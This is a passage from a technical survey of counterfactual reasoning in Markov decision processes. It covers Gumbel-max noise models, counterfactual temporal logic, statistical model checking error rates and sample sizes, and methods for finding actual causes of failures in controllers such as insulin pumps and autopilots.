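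The Gumbel-max model can still give odd answers. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) gives an example in which a system could move to state 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and it moved to state 1. From a different starting state, it would move to state 0 with probability 0.4 and to state 2 with probability 0.6. Given the recorded move, the model raises the 0.6 to 0.65. But state 2 was possible on the recorded step and didn't occur, which gives little reason to think it more likely. The probability rises because neither state 0 nor state 2 occurred, so both probably had low noise values. The noise then has less effect on which of the two occurs, and the more probable one occurs more often.

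### A light that went off by itself

The PCFTL paper illustrates the calculation with a light that is either on or off. The action "switch" changes its state with probability 0.9, and "do nothing" leaves its state unchanged with probability 0.9. On the recorded path, the light was off, came on after "switch", and then went off after "do nothing", an outcome with a probability of only 0.1. The aim is to work out what would have happened on this path under a policy of always switching.

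The first step involves the same state and action as the record, so the light comes on for certain. For the second step, the record shows that "off" beat "on" under "do nothing":

$$\log 0.1 + G_{\mathit{off}} > \log 0.9 + G_{\mathit{on}}, \quad\text{so}\quad G_{\mathit{off}} - G_{\mathit{on}} > \log 9 \approx 2.2.$$

Choosing "switch" swaps the two probabilities, so the light goes off whenever $G_{\mathit{off}} - G_{\mathit{on}} > -2.2$. The observed outcome implies that this difference is greater than 2.2, so the light would have gone off with probability 1, compared with 0.9 if we ignore the observation.

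If the light had stayed on as expected, the same reasoning would have given a counterfactual probability of 0.8/0.9, or about 89%, that switching would have turned it off. The two answers average to the correct overall figure of 90%, because 10% of records give 100% and the other 90% give 89%. Oberst and Sontag prove that this holds in general. An analyst can therefore split a policy's average effect into contributions from individual records and ask an expert to review the ones where the two policies differ most.

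A different mechanism with the same transition probabilities would reverse the answer for this record. If a fault inverts the effect of any action on 10% of steps, the fault that turned the light off would have kept it on if someone had pressed the switch.

### Sampling the noise

With more than two states, analysts usually sample the noise instead of solving inequalities. In the simplest method, rejection sampling, the analyst draws a set of Gumbel values, one for each state, and computes which next state they produce from the recorded state and action. She keeps the set only if that matches the state that actually came next. For the light's unexpected change, she would keep about 100 sets out of 1,000. Investigations often concern much rarer events, and for a transition with probability 1 in 10,000, she would need to draw about 10,000 sets for each one she kept.

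Oberst and Sontag describe a faster method that discards no samples. It works because the highest score has a standard Gumbel distribution regardless of which state has it. The analyst draws this maximum first and assigns it to the recorded next state. She then draws the other states' scores from their own distributions, truncated at the maximum, and subtracts each state's $\log p$ from its score to get the noise.

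To find the counterfactual outcome, the analyst adds each sampled set of noise values to the log-probabilities of the possible next states, given the new state and action. The next state with the highest total is the outcome for that sample. A state's estimated counterfactual probability is the share of samples in which it is the outcome.

### Building the counterfactual MDP

Under a different policy, the system may reach states that it never visited on the record, so the analyst needs these probabilities for every state and action at every recorded step. Write $G'_{s,t}$ for noise that fits the recorded transition at step $t$. Then

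$$P'_t(s' \mid s,a) = \Pr\Big(s' = \arg\max_{s''}\,\{\log P(s'' \mid s,a) + G'_{s'',t}\}\Big).$$

These are the transition probabilities of the counterfactual MDP. They vary from step to step because each recorded transition gives information about the noise at that step. Adding the step number to the state makes this an ordinary MDP that standard verification tools can handle. This MDP starts in the first recorded state and uses the original probabilities after the record ends.

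For the light, the chance of being off after each step is:

| Step | Light before | Action | Ordinary probability of "off" | Counterfactual probability of "off" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Switch (recorded) | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1 | Off | Do nothing | 0.9 | 0.89 |
| 2 | On | Do nothing (recorded) | 0.1 | 1 |
| 2 | On | Switch | 0.9 | 1 |
| 2 | Off | Do nothing | 0.9 | 1 |
| 2 | Off | Switch | 0.1 | 1 |

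According to this model, no policy would have left the light on at the end. When there are only two possible outcomes, the Gumbel-max model treats a recorded failure as certain under every action that was at least as likely to cause it as the action taken, however small the risk. For example, if a manoeuvre with a one-in-a-million risk of crashing did end in a crash, then under the model any other manoeuvre with at least that risk would have crashed too.

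An implementation has a bug if it fails either of two checks. When the policy is unchanged, it must return the recorded path with probability 1, even with sampled noise, because rejection sampling discards every draw that would have led elsewhere. When the record contains only one state, it must return the ordinary MDP. Passing both checks doesn't support the Gumbel-max assumption, because any structural causal model that matches the MDP would also pass, including the one with the inverting fault.

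The construction also assumes that the noise is independent across steps, so if one unrecorded fault caused several of the recorded transitions, the counterfactual MDP doesn't model that fault's effects after the record ends.

### When the record stops mattering

A new policy can lead the system far from its recorded path. Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024) show in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* that the record may then have no effect on the result. The observed transition gives information only about the noise for states that could have followed the recorded state and action. If the new state and action can't lead to any of those states, all the relevant noise values keep their original distribution, so the "counterfactual" probabilities are the MDP's ordinary transition probabilities. The analyst is then simulating an average run instead of the particular accident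 she meant to study.

An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. A robot in a corridor of numbered cells tries to stay where it is. It succeeds 80% of the time, slips one cell left 10% of the time and slips one cell right 10% of the time. In the recorded path, it was in cell 5, from which it could reach only cells 4, 5 and 6, and it slipped to cell 6. Under the new policy, it would have been in cell 9 then, from which it could reach only cells 8, 9 and 10. The two sets of cells don't overlap, so the recorded slip doesn't change the robot's chances of slipping from cell 9, which are still 10% each way.

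If the new policy would have put the robot in cell 7, the Gumbel-max model gives it a 53% chance of slipping left to cell 6. That is five times the usual chance, even though the recorded slip was to the right. This happens because the model attaches noise to destinations, so the recorded slip raises the probability of reaching cell 6, not the probability of another slip to the right. If the analyst instead applied the same model to the moves "left", "stay" and "right", the robot would be certain to slip right to cell 8. Both versions describe the same MDP, so the choice of outcome labels is itself a causal assumption. For a physical system, labels that correspond to the forces involved seem safer.

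Kazemi and colleagues define the record as having one-step influence on a state and action at time $t$ if that pair shares at least one possible next state with the recorded state and action at that time. This is easy to check from the MDP. Comparing the counterfactual probabilities with the ordinary ones would be less reliable, because the sampled probabilities contain random error.

Requiring one-step influence everywhere could force the new path to stay almost identical to the recorded one. The weaker condition of $k$-step influence requires only that some path of $k$ steps from the current state and action includes a point with one-step influence. If the record has too few steps left to check this, the influence is assumed to hold. A larger $k$ gives the new path more freedom, and once $k$ reaches the length of the record, the condition has no effect.

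They fix this by pruning the counterfactual MDP before searching it for a better policy. The algorithm finds the states that could have come next at each recorded step, then works backwards to find every state that can reach one of them within $k$ steps. It keeps only the transitions between these states and removes every action that might lead outside them. For a simulated epidemic, pruning with $k = 7$ reduced the model from 19,355 states to 210.

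They tested the method on three simulated systems:

- **Grid world.** A robot on a four-by-four grid had fallen into a dangerous state at step 3 of an 11-step record. For $k$ up to 6, the best policy was no improvement, because every permitted path led back to the danger. From $k = 7$, the robot could reach its goal.
- **Epidemic.** The recorded policy did nothing for seven steps. Without the influence condition, the best policy vaccinated the one infected person immediately and ended the epidemic. With it, the policies reduced infections by less.
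- **Sepsis.** For a simulated patient who died, only large values of $k$ allowed a better outcome. For one who neither died nor recovered enough for discharge, $k = 3$ was enough to reach the best possible value.

Kazemi and colleagues conclude that one can find good policies that remain under the record's influence. But this was hardest for disasters, the cases investigators care about most. Often the best way to prevent a disaster is to act very differently at the start, which takes the path away from the record.

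The condition is also fairly weak. A counterfactual step counts as influenced even if it shares only one very unlikely next state with the observed step, and $k$-step influence requires only that a path back to the record exists, which a particular run might never take. An operator evaluating one fixed policy can't prune the actions it takes, but she can report the share of counterfactual steps that have one-step influence. If that share is low, she should describe the result as mostly a forecast for a typical run.

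This loss of influence is a feature of the Gumbel-max model, and other models that fit the same MDP can behave differently. Lally and colleagues point out that when two state-action pairs have no possible next states in common, counterfactual stability does not constrain how they respond to the same noise.

### Continuous states

A glucose reading or a car's speed is naturally a continuous number. For such systems, an analyst can go back to equations that she can solve for the noise. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2023), in *Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces*, assume that exactly one noise value explains each recorded transition. If the equation is $S_{t+1} = g(S_t, A_t, U_t)$ and $g^{-1}$ recovers the noise, the counterfactual next state from state $s$ under action $a$ is

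$$s' = g\big(s,\, a,\, g^{-1}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\big).$$

With the noise held fixed, each sequence of actions leads to one path. In the experiments, the equation has the form $h(s,a) + \phi(s,a)\,U$, where $h$ is the predicted value, $U$ is the noise and $\phi$ is its scale. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model predicted a blood pressure of 70 with a scale of 5, and the patient's was 60. The noise was therefore $(60 - 70)/5 = -2$. If more fluid would have changed the prediction to 80 and the scale to 4, the same noise would have given her a blood pressure of $80 + 4 \times (-2) = 72$.

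Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez cite a proof that when noise has several dimensions, different one-to-one equations learned from data can fit perfectly and still give different counterfactuals. They therefore also require each measurement to have its own noise term, though the terms may be correlated. They prove that two such models with the same transition probabilities give the same counterfactuals.

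In the form the method uses, this condition implies that a patient who did unusually badly under one treatment would have done equally badly, relative to what was expected, under any other. That would be wrong for someone who reacts badly to one drug but well to its alternative. The method also assumes that there are no hidden confounders, and that similar patients with the same treatment and noise develop similarly. The similarity assumption mainly makes the search for better actions efficient.

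The study applied the method to 15,992 sepsis patients from the MIMIC-III database, each with 10 to 20 treatment decisions at four-hour intervals. Two neural networks learned the prediction and the scale from the records. For each patient, an algorithm then changed at most three decisions to find the treatment sequence that would have most reduced the total SOFA score, a standard measure of organ failure. The median improvement was 5%. For 176 patients, about 1%, it was at least 15%.

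Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez interpret the small median as a sign that most of the clinicians' choices were close to optimal. The data support this only weakly, because no one can check the counterfactual scores against real outcomes. For a patient with 12 decisions, the algorithm picks the sequence the model scores highest out of more than 3 million, so it will tend to pick ones where the model overestimates the outcome. Hidden confounding could also have shifted the results in either direction if doctors acted on signs of severity that the database lacks. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez suggest a more modest use, in which experts review the patients with the largest improvements. For one such patient, the algorithm recommended more fluid early on and replaced some of the later fluid with vasopressors, which they call plausible but anecdotal.

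*Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for better alternatives when the actions, such as insulin doses, are continuous too. It defines a counterfactual path as one that starts in the same state and earns a higher total reward under different actions. That definition alone doesn't require the same noise, so the higher reward could come from better luck. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) warns against this mistake in learned simulators. Unless a simulator correctly infers the unobserved factors behind the record, its alternative history is "only conditional generation with causal language attached".

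### Editing the recorded path with a learned simulator

*Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov et al., 2026) trains simulators to do this inference. An ordinary learned simulator, or world model, predicts the next state from the current state and action. The paper's counterfactual world model also receives a recorded transition and predicts how it would have turned out with a different state or action but the same noise. This can be easier than ordinary prediction because the record already shows what the weather or the other drivers did.

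The most direct way to train a counterfactual model is on pairs of transitions that share the same noise, but only a simulator can produce such pairs. For real systems, Kim and colleagues train an ordinary diffusion model, which turns random noise into a predicted next state through many small steps. They run the model backwards from the recorded next state to find the noise that would have generated it, then run it forwards from that noise with the new action.

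A counterfactual for one observed path can be proved exact even if the model is wrong about how the noise is distributed. Suppose a model adds wind to a drone's position correctly but underestimates how often strong gusts occur. Its forecasts would include too few strong gusts, but it could still recover the gust on a recorded flight by subtracting the position it predicts without wind from the recorded position. It could then apply that gust to a different manoeuvre. For the counterfactual to be exact, the model must be invertible in its noise, and the noise distribution must be its only error. Under further conditions, small errors elsewhere in the model cause only proportionally small errors in the counterfactual.

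"Exact" here means exact for one structural causal model that fits the MDP, and that model may not be the true one. Kim and colleagues don't need the true model because they use the counterfactuals to reduce the effect of luck when training a policy, and any model that fits gives the right result on average. But an accident investigator needs the right answer for a single flight, which a model that fits the MDP may not give.

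## Deciding whether the formula holds

A counterfactual MDP and a new policy together determine the value of $I_{@t}.P_{=?}(\phi)$. The analyst still has to find out whether that value is above or below the threshold. She can calculate the probability exactly, or simulate paths and count how many satisfy $\phi$. Kazemi and colleagues prove that the exact method works for PCFTL, but they implement simulation.

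### Calculating the probability

We can check the formula by hand in a small case. Take the light that "switch" flips with probability 0.9, and suppose that on the record it came on after "switch" and then, as expected, stayed on after "do nothing". The formula $I_{@2}.P_{\ge 0.8}(\mathcal{F}_{[3,3]}\,\mathit{on})$ means that a policy of always switching would have had at least an 80% chance of leaving the light on one step after the record ends. The first switch turns the light on for certain, and the second turns it off with a counterfactual probability of 8/9. The third step is beyond the record, so the ordinary probabilities apply. The light ends up on with probability $\tfrac{8}{9} \times 0.9 + \tfrac{1}{9} \times 0.1 \approx 0.811$, which is above 0.8, so the formula is true.

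The general procedure adapts the standard algorithm for PCTL*, which starts with the innermost parts of a formula and finds the set of states where each part is true. In PCFTL the truth of a part can depend on the recent path, so the procedure has to find sets of paths instead. Kazemi and colleagues turn these paths back into states by making each state of the MDP also record the last few states visited, enough to cover the furthest that any intervention reaches back. An ordinary PCTL* checker can then complete the procedure.

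For a fixed amount of memory, the checker's running time is polynomial in the size of the model. It is doubly exponential in the length of $\phi$, because the checker translates $\phi$ into an automaton. The model grows exponentially with memory, so a 100-state system that remembers 12 states has up to $10^{24}$ combinations. An analyst can avoid this growth if she has one recorded path and $\phi$ doesn't nest one counterfactual inside another, since she then needs only the counterfactual MDP for that path. For the same system and 12 recorded transitions, that MDP has about 1,300 states. The answer is exact for the transition probabilities she puts in, though she may have estimated them by sampling noise.

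### Sampling until the evidence is strong enough

In statistical model checking, a computer draws noise that fits the record, runs the new policy with it, and checks whether the resulting path satisfies $\phi$. It repeats this until a statistical test gives a result. Every path has to end, so the time bounds in $\phi$ must be finite.

No test can keep both kinds of error rare if the true probability might equal the threshold exactly. *Statistical Model Checking* (2010), an overview of the field, describes the usual remedy, an indifference region around the threshold within which the analyst is willing to accept either verdict. Kazemi and colleagues combine this with the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald invented. In their experiments the threshold is 0.9 and the region extends 0.02 on each side, so the test compares a probability of 0.88 with one of 0.92.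 After $m$ paths, of which $d$ satisfied $\phi$, it computes how much better 0.88 explains the results than 0.92 does:

$$\Lambda = \frac{0.88^{d} \times 0.12^{\,m-d}}{0.92^{d} \times 0.08^{\,m-d}}.$$

The ratio $\Lambda$ starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 0.88/0.92, or about 0.957, and each failure by 0.12/0.08 = 1.5. The stopping points depend on the permitted chance of rejecting a true formula, $\alpha = 0.05$, and the permitted chance of accepting a false one, $\beta = 0.2$. The analyst accepts the formula when $\Lambda$ falls to $\beta/(1-\alpha) \approx 0.21$, rejects it when $\Lambda$ reaches $(1-\beta)/\alpha = 16$, and otherwise draws another path.

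Starting from nothing, 36 successes in a row are enough to accept, since $0.957^{36} \approx 0.20$, and 7 failures in a row are enough to reject, since $1.5^7 \approx 17$. One failure cancels about nine successes. If the true probability is 0.9, there are nine successes for every failure on average, so the ratio hardly drifts in either direction and the test takes a long time to stop. Wald's approximations give these averages:

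| True probability of $\phi$ | Average number of paths before a verdict |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 |
| 0.88 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 240 |
| 0.92 | 160 |
| 0.95 | 70 |
| 1 | 36 |

When the true probability is exactly 0.9, the formula $P_{\ge 0.9}(\phi)$ is true, but the test rejects it about 39% of the time. The stated error rates allow this because they apply only outside the indifference region. *Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties* (2019) explicitly assumes that the true probability lies outside this region. In the light example above, the probability is 0.811 and the threshold is 0.8, so if the region extended 0.02 on each side, the error rates would not apply. Halving the region would put 0.811 just outside it, but would roughly quadruple the number of paths needed near the threshold, from 240 to about 970.

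The two error rates are a strange choice for safety work, because the experiments allow a 20% chance of accepting a false formula, and so approving an unsafe policy, but only a 5% chance of rejecting a safe one. Swapping the rates would raise the number of consecutive successes needed to accept the formula to 63 and lower the number of consecutive failures needed to reject it to 4. The extra paths would be easy to generate because they are simulated.

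A stricter threshold also needs a narrower indifference region, because 0.02 on each side of a 0.99 threshold would reach past 1. With 0.005 on each side and both error rates at 5%, the test accepts after 292 successes in a row.

Requirements often come in groups, such as no low glucose readings and no very high ones. To check that $N$ formulas all hold, Kazemi and colleagues test each with an error rate of $\alpha/N$ instead of $\alpha$ and leave $\beta$ unchanged. Any of the $N$ tests could wrongly reject its formula, and these chances add up to at most $\alpha$. The combination is wrongly accepted only if every false formula passes its test, which has a probability of at most $\beta$.

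### Choosing the number of paths in advance

If the analyst wants the probability itself, she can fix the sample size beforehand with Hoeffding's inequality. For outcomes between $x_l$ and $x_u$, an error of at most $\delta$ with confidence $1-\alpha$ needs

$$n = \left\lceil \frac{(x_u - x_l)^2 \ln(2/\alpha)}{2\delta^2} \right\rceil$$

paths. A path either satisfies $\phi$ or doesn't, so the range is 1, and an error of 0.02 at 95% confidence takes 4,612 paths. The difference between two policies' outcomes can be −1, 0 or 1. That doubles the range and quadruples the sample, to 18,445 pairs of paths. For a reward the range grows with the number of steps. Estimating the expected number of in-range glucose readings out of 12, to within half a reading, takes 1,063 paths.

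These figures are safe but higher than necessary for probabilities. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)*, recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval, which needs at most 9,701 paths for an error of 0.01, compared with 18,445 for Hoeffding's inequality. For an error of 0.02, the Clopper-Pearson maximum is about 2,450 paths.

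Any valid interval can also decide a formula with a threshold. For $P_{\ge 0.9}(\phi)$, the answer is yes if the whole interval is at or above 0.9, no if it is all below, and unknown otherwise. The choice of interval can matter as much as the sample size. If 4,197 of 4,612 paths succeed (91%), Hoeffding's interval is 0.89 to 0.93, so the answer is unknown. The Clopper-Pearson interval from the same paths is about 0.901 to 0.918, so the answer is yes.

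Budde and colleagues show that recomputing the interval after every path and stopping once it is narrow enough makes it miss the true value more often than stated, even when the interval would have been valid at a fixed sample size. Of the ten tools they surveyed that let users specify the error in advance when estimating a probability, only two used a method with a proven guarantee by default.

### Running both policies on the same noise

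To test whether one policy is safer than another, Kazemi and colleagues run both policies on each draw of noise and record the difference between the two outcomes. Simulating the policies separately and subtracting would give the same difference on average, but pairing usually makes the difference less variable.

Suppose the old policy succeeds on 90% of draws and the new one on 93%, including every draw on which the old one succeeds. With separate runs, the variance of a single difference is $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.93 \times 0.07 \approx 0.155$. With paired runs, the difference is 1 on 3% of draws and 0 on the rest, so its variance is $0.03 \times 0.97 \approx 0.029$. Pairing therefore gives the same precision with about a fifth as many runs. It reduces the variance only when the two policies tend to succeed on the same draws. If noise that helped one policy usually hurt the other, pairing would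 increase the variance.

Pairing doesn't help when the new policy is compared with the one that produced the record and $\phi$ covers only the recorded period. Replaying the old policy then gives the same outcome every time, so it adds no variability for pairing to remove.

For paired differences and rewards, Kazemi and colleagues use a version of the sequential test based on the T distribution, with the indifference region measured in standard deviations. This test fails if the two policies are identical, because every difference is then 0 and so is the standard deviation, so a separate test catches that case. The error rates are also less trustworthy here, because the test assumes roughly normal data, and data with rare disasters isn't normal. Budde and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a system in which a rare large reward accounts for the whole average. A textbook 95% normal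 interval from 500 paths contained the true average only about 39% of the time. In most of the samples where the interval missed, the rare event presumably never occurred.

### The grid-world experiments

The first experiment in the PCFTL paper uses a robot on a four-by-four grid that must reach a goal within ten steps without entering an unsafe region. With probability 0.1, the robot moves somewhere other than where its policy directed it. The recorded policy was deliberately poor, and the replacement was the best policy for the task. In each of 1,000 repetitions, Kazemi and colleagues generated 100 recorded paths and drew 20 sets of noise for each path.

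The counterfactual success rates under the better policy were clearly higher than the recorded ones. They were lower if the switch to that policy came one step late. Switching also helped when the records were only two states long, so that most of each simulated path lay in the future.

These results are averages over many records, so simulating the better policy from the start would have produced the first comparison without any counterfactual reasoning. Kazemi and colleagues used this fact as a check and found the two distributions indistinguishable. This check tests the code but not the causal model. The experiment also provides little information about any single record, because 20 draws give a standard error of up to 11 percentage points.

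The second experiment uses MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds for training controllers. A robot on a six-by-six grid had 50 steps to complete one of four tasks: reach a goal (Empty); find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal (DoorKey); reach a door of a given colour (GoToDoor); or pick up an object and bring it to the goal (Fetch). For each task, Kazemi and colleagues trained one neural network for 10 million steps and another for only 200. The well-trained network produced the records, and the counterfactual question was whether the undertrained network would have had at least a 90% chance of success if it had taken over at the start or ten steps in.

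| Task | Trained policy: at least 90%? | Undertrained policy: at least 90%? | Undertrained policy better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | Yes (125 paths) | No (25; 25) | No (50; 50) |
| Empty | Yes (75) | No (25; 25) | No (50; 75) |
| Fetch | Yes (75) | No (25; 50) | No (75; 75) |
| GoToDoor | Yes (125) | No (25; 25) | No (50; 100) |

Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for a switch at the start and the second is for a switch after ten steps. All the counts are multiples of 25, which suggests that the software checked the stopping rule only once every 25 paths.

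Every verdict took 125 paths or fewer, so the method is fast when the answer is obvious. The answer was obvious here because one policy had 50,000 times as much training as the other. An operator would more often compare two competent policies whose failure rates are close together and close to the limit, where the sequential test is slowest. The experiments also used no physical system and no model learned from logs, because the grid worlds supplied their own dynamics. The MiniGrid formulas are about finishing a task, not avoiding harm. The experiments therefore support the claim that the procedure runs with neural policies and gives sensible answers, but they don't establish whether a verdict about a real pump or car would be correct.

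### What a verdict covers

Suppose the software returns "true" for $I_{@12}.P_{\ge 0.99}(\mathcal{G}_{[0,12]}\neg \mathit{low})$ with error rates of 5%. These rates cover only errors from sampling. A test like this gives the wrong verdict at most 5% of the time if the model has the right transition probabilities and noise mechanism and the true value is outside the indifference region.

More simulation can't correct a bad model. The car never skidded in 300 logged runs of hard braking, so a model that uses the raw frequencies gives skidding a probability of zero. Every simulated braking then succeeds, and after 292 of them the test accepts a 99% requirement. Yet the 300 runs are compatible with a skid rate of 1.2%, which would make the formula false. *Probability-Raising Causality for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes with PAC Guarantees* (2025) notes that earlier causal analyses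 of such systems, including the first version of PCFTL, left out uncertainty about the model itself. In Lally and colleagues' example of a learned model of sepsis treatment, changing one dose might prevent the bad outcome under the estimated probabilities, but under other models that the data also support, the patient would deteriorate whatever that dose was.

A counterfactual verdict also depends on the assumed noise mechanism, and any verdict depends on whether the formula asks the right question.

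The sampling error rate is not the probability that a given verdict is wrong. Suppose an engineer uses the settings from the MiniGrid experiments to test 100 candidate policies, 90 bad ones with a true success rate of 0.88 and 10 good ones with a rate of 0.92. She can expect to accept up to 18 of the bad policies and about 9 or 10 of the good ones, so nearly two-thirds of the policies she accepts could be bad.

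### When the bounds straddle the threshold

An analyst who doesn't want to rely on one model can bound each counterfactual transition probability over all the models that fit. Since this leaves no single distribution to sample from, she works backwards from the end of the path, choosing the least favourable probabilities at each step to get a lower bound on $\phi$, and then the most favourable to get an upper bound. If each of three steps is safe with a probability between 0.95 and 0.99, the whole path is safe with a probability between 0.857 and 0.970.

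A requirement of 0.85 holds under every model in this set, and one of 0.98 fails under every model. A requirement of 0.9 holds under some models and fails under others, so the software should report it as undetermined, along with the two bounds. Using the Gumbel-max value or the midpoint would give a definite verdict but hide this disagreement.

What to do next depends on why the range is wide. In Lally and colleagues' grid world, the average bounds on reward were 183 to 398 with the smaller log, and still 249 to 387 even with exact transition probabilities. If those were the bounds for one record, more data would settle whether the reward would have reached 200, but no amount of data would settle whether it would have reached 300. Recomputing the bounds as if the estimated probabilities were exact is a quick way to tell whether more data would settle the question.

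The analyst needs more records of the states and actions that most affect the bound if the statistical part is responsible, and knowledge about the mechanism if the causal part is. For example, an engineer might be able to say that a gust pushes the drone the same way under either manoeuvre, or add a sensor reading to the state so that less of the outcome counts as noise. The analyst should justify any such assumption, or any change to the threshold, on physical grounds before seeing which verdict it gives.

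If the range still straddles the threshold, the right response depends on the decision. An operator who wants approval for a new policy hasn't shown that it meets the requirement, so the old one should stay in use. She may also find that she didn't need a counterfactual, because whether to switch now is an interventional question whose answer doesn't depend on the noise mechanism. An accident investigator does need the counterfactual, and may have to report that the records aren't enough to determine whether the other policy would have prevented the accident.

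## Finding the decisions that caused a failure and the smallest repair

Even when the formula shows that another policy would have prevented an accident, the investigator may not know which of the old policy's decisions caused it. Two insulin-pump policies can choose different doses dozens of times a day, and perhaps only one of those differences caused the accident. The obvious test, which lawyers call the "but for" test, is to change one recorded decision at a time and check whether the failure still happens.

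The but-for test fails when something else would have produced the same outcome. Suppose an insulin pump gets a falsely high glucose reading, and its main controller responds with a large dose. A backup controller checks five minutes later and gives the dose itself if the main one hasn't. In the recorded run, the main controller gave the dose, the backup did nothing, and the patient's glucose went low. Without the main controller's dose, the backup would have acted on the same false reading, and her glucose would still have gone low. The but-for test therefore doesn't count the main controller's dose as a cause, even though it was the only dose she received.

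### Halpern and Pearl's definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl defined an *actual cause* in a way that handles such cases. Their definition needs structural equations. For the pump, let $R$ be the false reading, $M$ the main controller's dose, $B$ the backup's dose and $L$ low glucose, each 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't:

$$M = R, \qquad B = R\,(1 - M), \qquad L = \max(M, B).$$

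On the recorded path, $R = 1$, $M = 1$, $B = 0$ and $L = 1$.

In the version that Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour (2024), in *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality using Abstraction-Refinement*, adapt for control systems, $X = x$ is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets these conditions:

- **AC1.** $X = x$ and the outcome both occurred.
- **AC2.** One can hold some of the other variables, $W$, at chosen values so that (a) changing $X$ prevents the outcome, and (b) putting $X$ back to $x$ restores it, even if one also fixes any of the remaining variables at their recorded values.
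- **AC3.** No smaller part of $X$ meets AC1 and AC2.

The main controller's dose, $M$, passes the test. Both the dose and the low reading occurred. If we hold the backup at $B = 0$, changing $M$ to 0 keeps glucose normal, and changing it back to 1 makes glucose low again. $M$ is a single variable, so it has no smaller part to test.

AC2 includes part (b) because the changes to $W$ alone might prevent the outcome. Suppose the pump's display was lit at noon. If we hold both doses at 0 and switch off the display, glucose stays normal, which satisfies part (a). But glucose also stays normal if we keep the doses at 0 and switch the display back on, so part (b) fails and the display isn't a cause.

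The false reading is also an actual cause, and it satisfies AC2 without the analyst holding anything fixed. Reprogramming only the main controller to withhold the noon dose won't protect the patient, because the backup will then act. AC2 lets the analyst keep the backup inactive, but a real repair has to work while the backup responds normally. The engineer has to correct the reading or change both controllers.

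### Causes that raise the probability of failure

*On Probability-Raising Causality in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2022) defines causes without structural equations. Roughly, a set of states causes a failure if reaching it makes the failure more likely, whatever policy the system follows. An engineer can find such states from the transition probabilities alone and use them as warnings.

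They are less useful for explaining one accident. Suppose that after a false reading, the main controller's dose causes low glucose 90% of the time and the backup's dose 95% of the time. Using the main controller then lowers the risk. Yet when the main controller doses and the patient goes low, that dose caused the low glucose. Something that isn't a cause can also be mistaken for one. An alarm that sounds when glucose starts to fall predicts low readings well, but silencing it wouldn't help the patient.

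*Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (Rafieioskouei, Rogale and Bonakdarpour, 2025) therefore uses a definition from the philosopher Luke Fenton-Glynn. The suspected cause must raise the probability of failure while the variables in $W$ keep their actual values. With the backup held inactive, the main controller's dose raises the probability of low glucose from 0 to 90%, so the dose counts as a cause.

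Rafieioskouei and colleagues use the example of a mountain car trying to get out of its valley. From the start, the car reaches one of two states with equal probability. In one of them, state A, it is moving slowly and accelerating to the right, and it fails from there with probability $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.69$. From the other state, it fails with probability 0.3. The probability of passing through A and failing is therefore $0.5 \times 0.69 = 0.345$, and the probability of failing without passing through A is $0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.15$. Since 0.345 is larger, they conclude that A is a cause.

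This comparison combines how dangerous A is with how often the car reaches it. If the car reached A only 20% of the time, the figures would be 0.138 and 0.24, and A would no longer count as a cause, although it would still more than double the risk. Comparing 0.69 with 0.3 would avoid this problem. The printed formula also doesn't quite match the example, because it requires only that failure is still possible after A, which gives 0.5 instead of 0.345. Taken literally, the formula could label a state as a cause because nearly every run passes through it, even if that state hardly ever led to failure.

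### When the cause is a pattern over time

Halpern and Pearl define an actual cause as a list of variables and their values, which is awkward for a system that runs indefinitely. Suppose a pump never doses again because its sensor sends no reports from step 5 onwards. A report at any one of those steps would have restarted the pump, so each missing report is a cause, and there are infinitely many of them.

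In *Temporal Causality in Reactive Systems*, Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2022) allow the cause to be a temporal property of the inputs, such as "the sensor is silent at every step from 5 onwards". The effect is also a temporal property, in this case "the pump never doses again". To test a proposed cause, they compare the recorded run with the most similar runs in which the cause is absent, much as Finkbeiner and Siber do for what-if statements. *Checking and Sketching Causes on Temporal Sequences* (Beutner, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that checks a proposed cause or completes a partly written one. Neither approach uses probabilities, so both suit a digital controller with a known design better than a patient's metabolism.

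### Searching thousands of runs

Checking one suspected cause is manageable, but an investigator usually has many suspects. A path with 20 decisions has about a million possible sets of decisions to blame. Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour automate the search with an SMT solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic constraints or shows that there are none. Given a collection of runs, the solver looks for a decision that meets three requirements:

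1. The decision occurs in a run that fails.
2. Some other run lacks the decision and doesn't fail.
3. Every run that includes the decision and matches the failing run on the relevant variables also fails.

They leave out AC3, so the result may include decisions that didn't matter.

The third requirement takes a lot of computation to check because it covers every run. The paper's method, abstraction-refinement, starts by looking for the failing run and the successful one in a small sample, and adds more runs if it can't find them. It then checks the third requirement on a simplified model that merges similar states. If the requirement holds there, it also holds for the full set of runs. Otherwise, the method removes states that exist only because of the merging and tries again. The search may never finish, but any cause it finds provably meets the requirements on the full set.

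They tested this on the mountain car, on Lunar Lander (a simulated spacecraft that must land on a pad) and on a simulated F-16 autopilot. The search needs successes as well as failures from similar situations, so they ran 47 neural networks on the car and over 570 on the lander. With abstraction, the search processed 80,000 lander runs in under 250 seconds, while the solver without abstraction reached the 20-minute limit at 20,000 runs.

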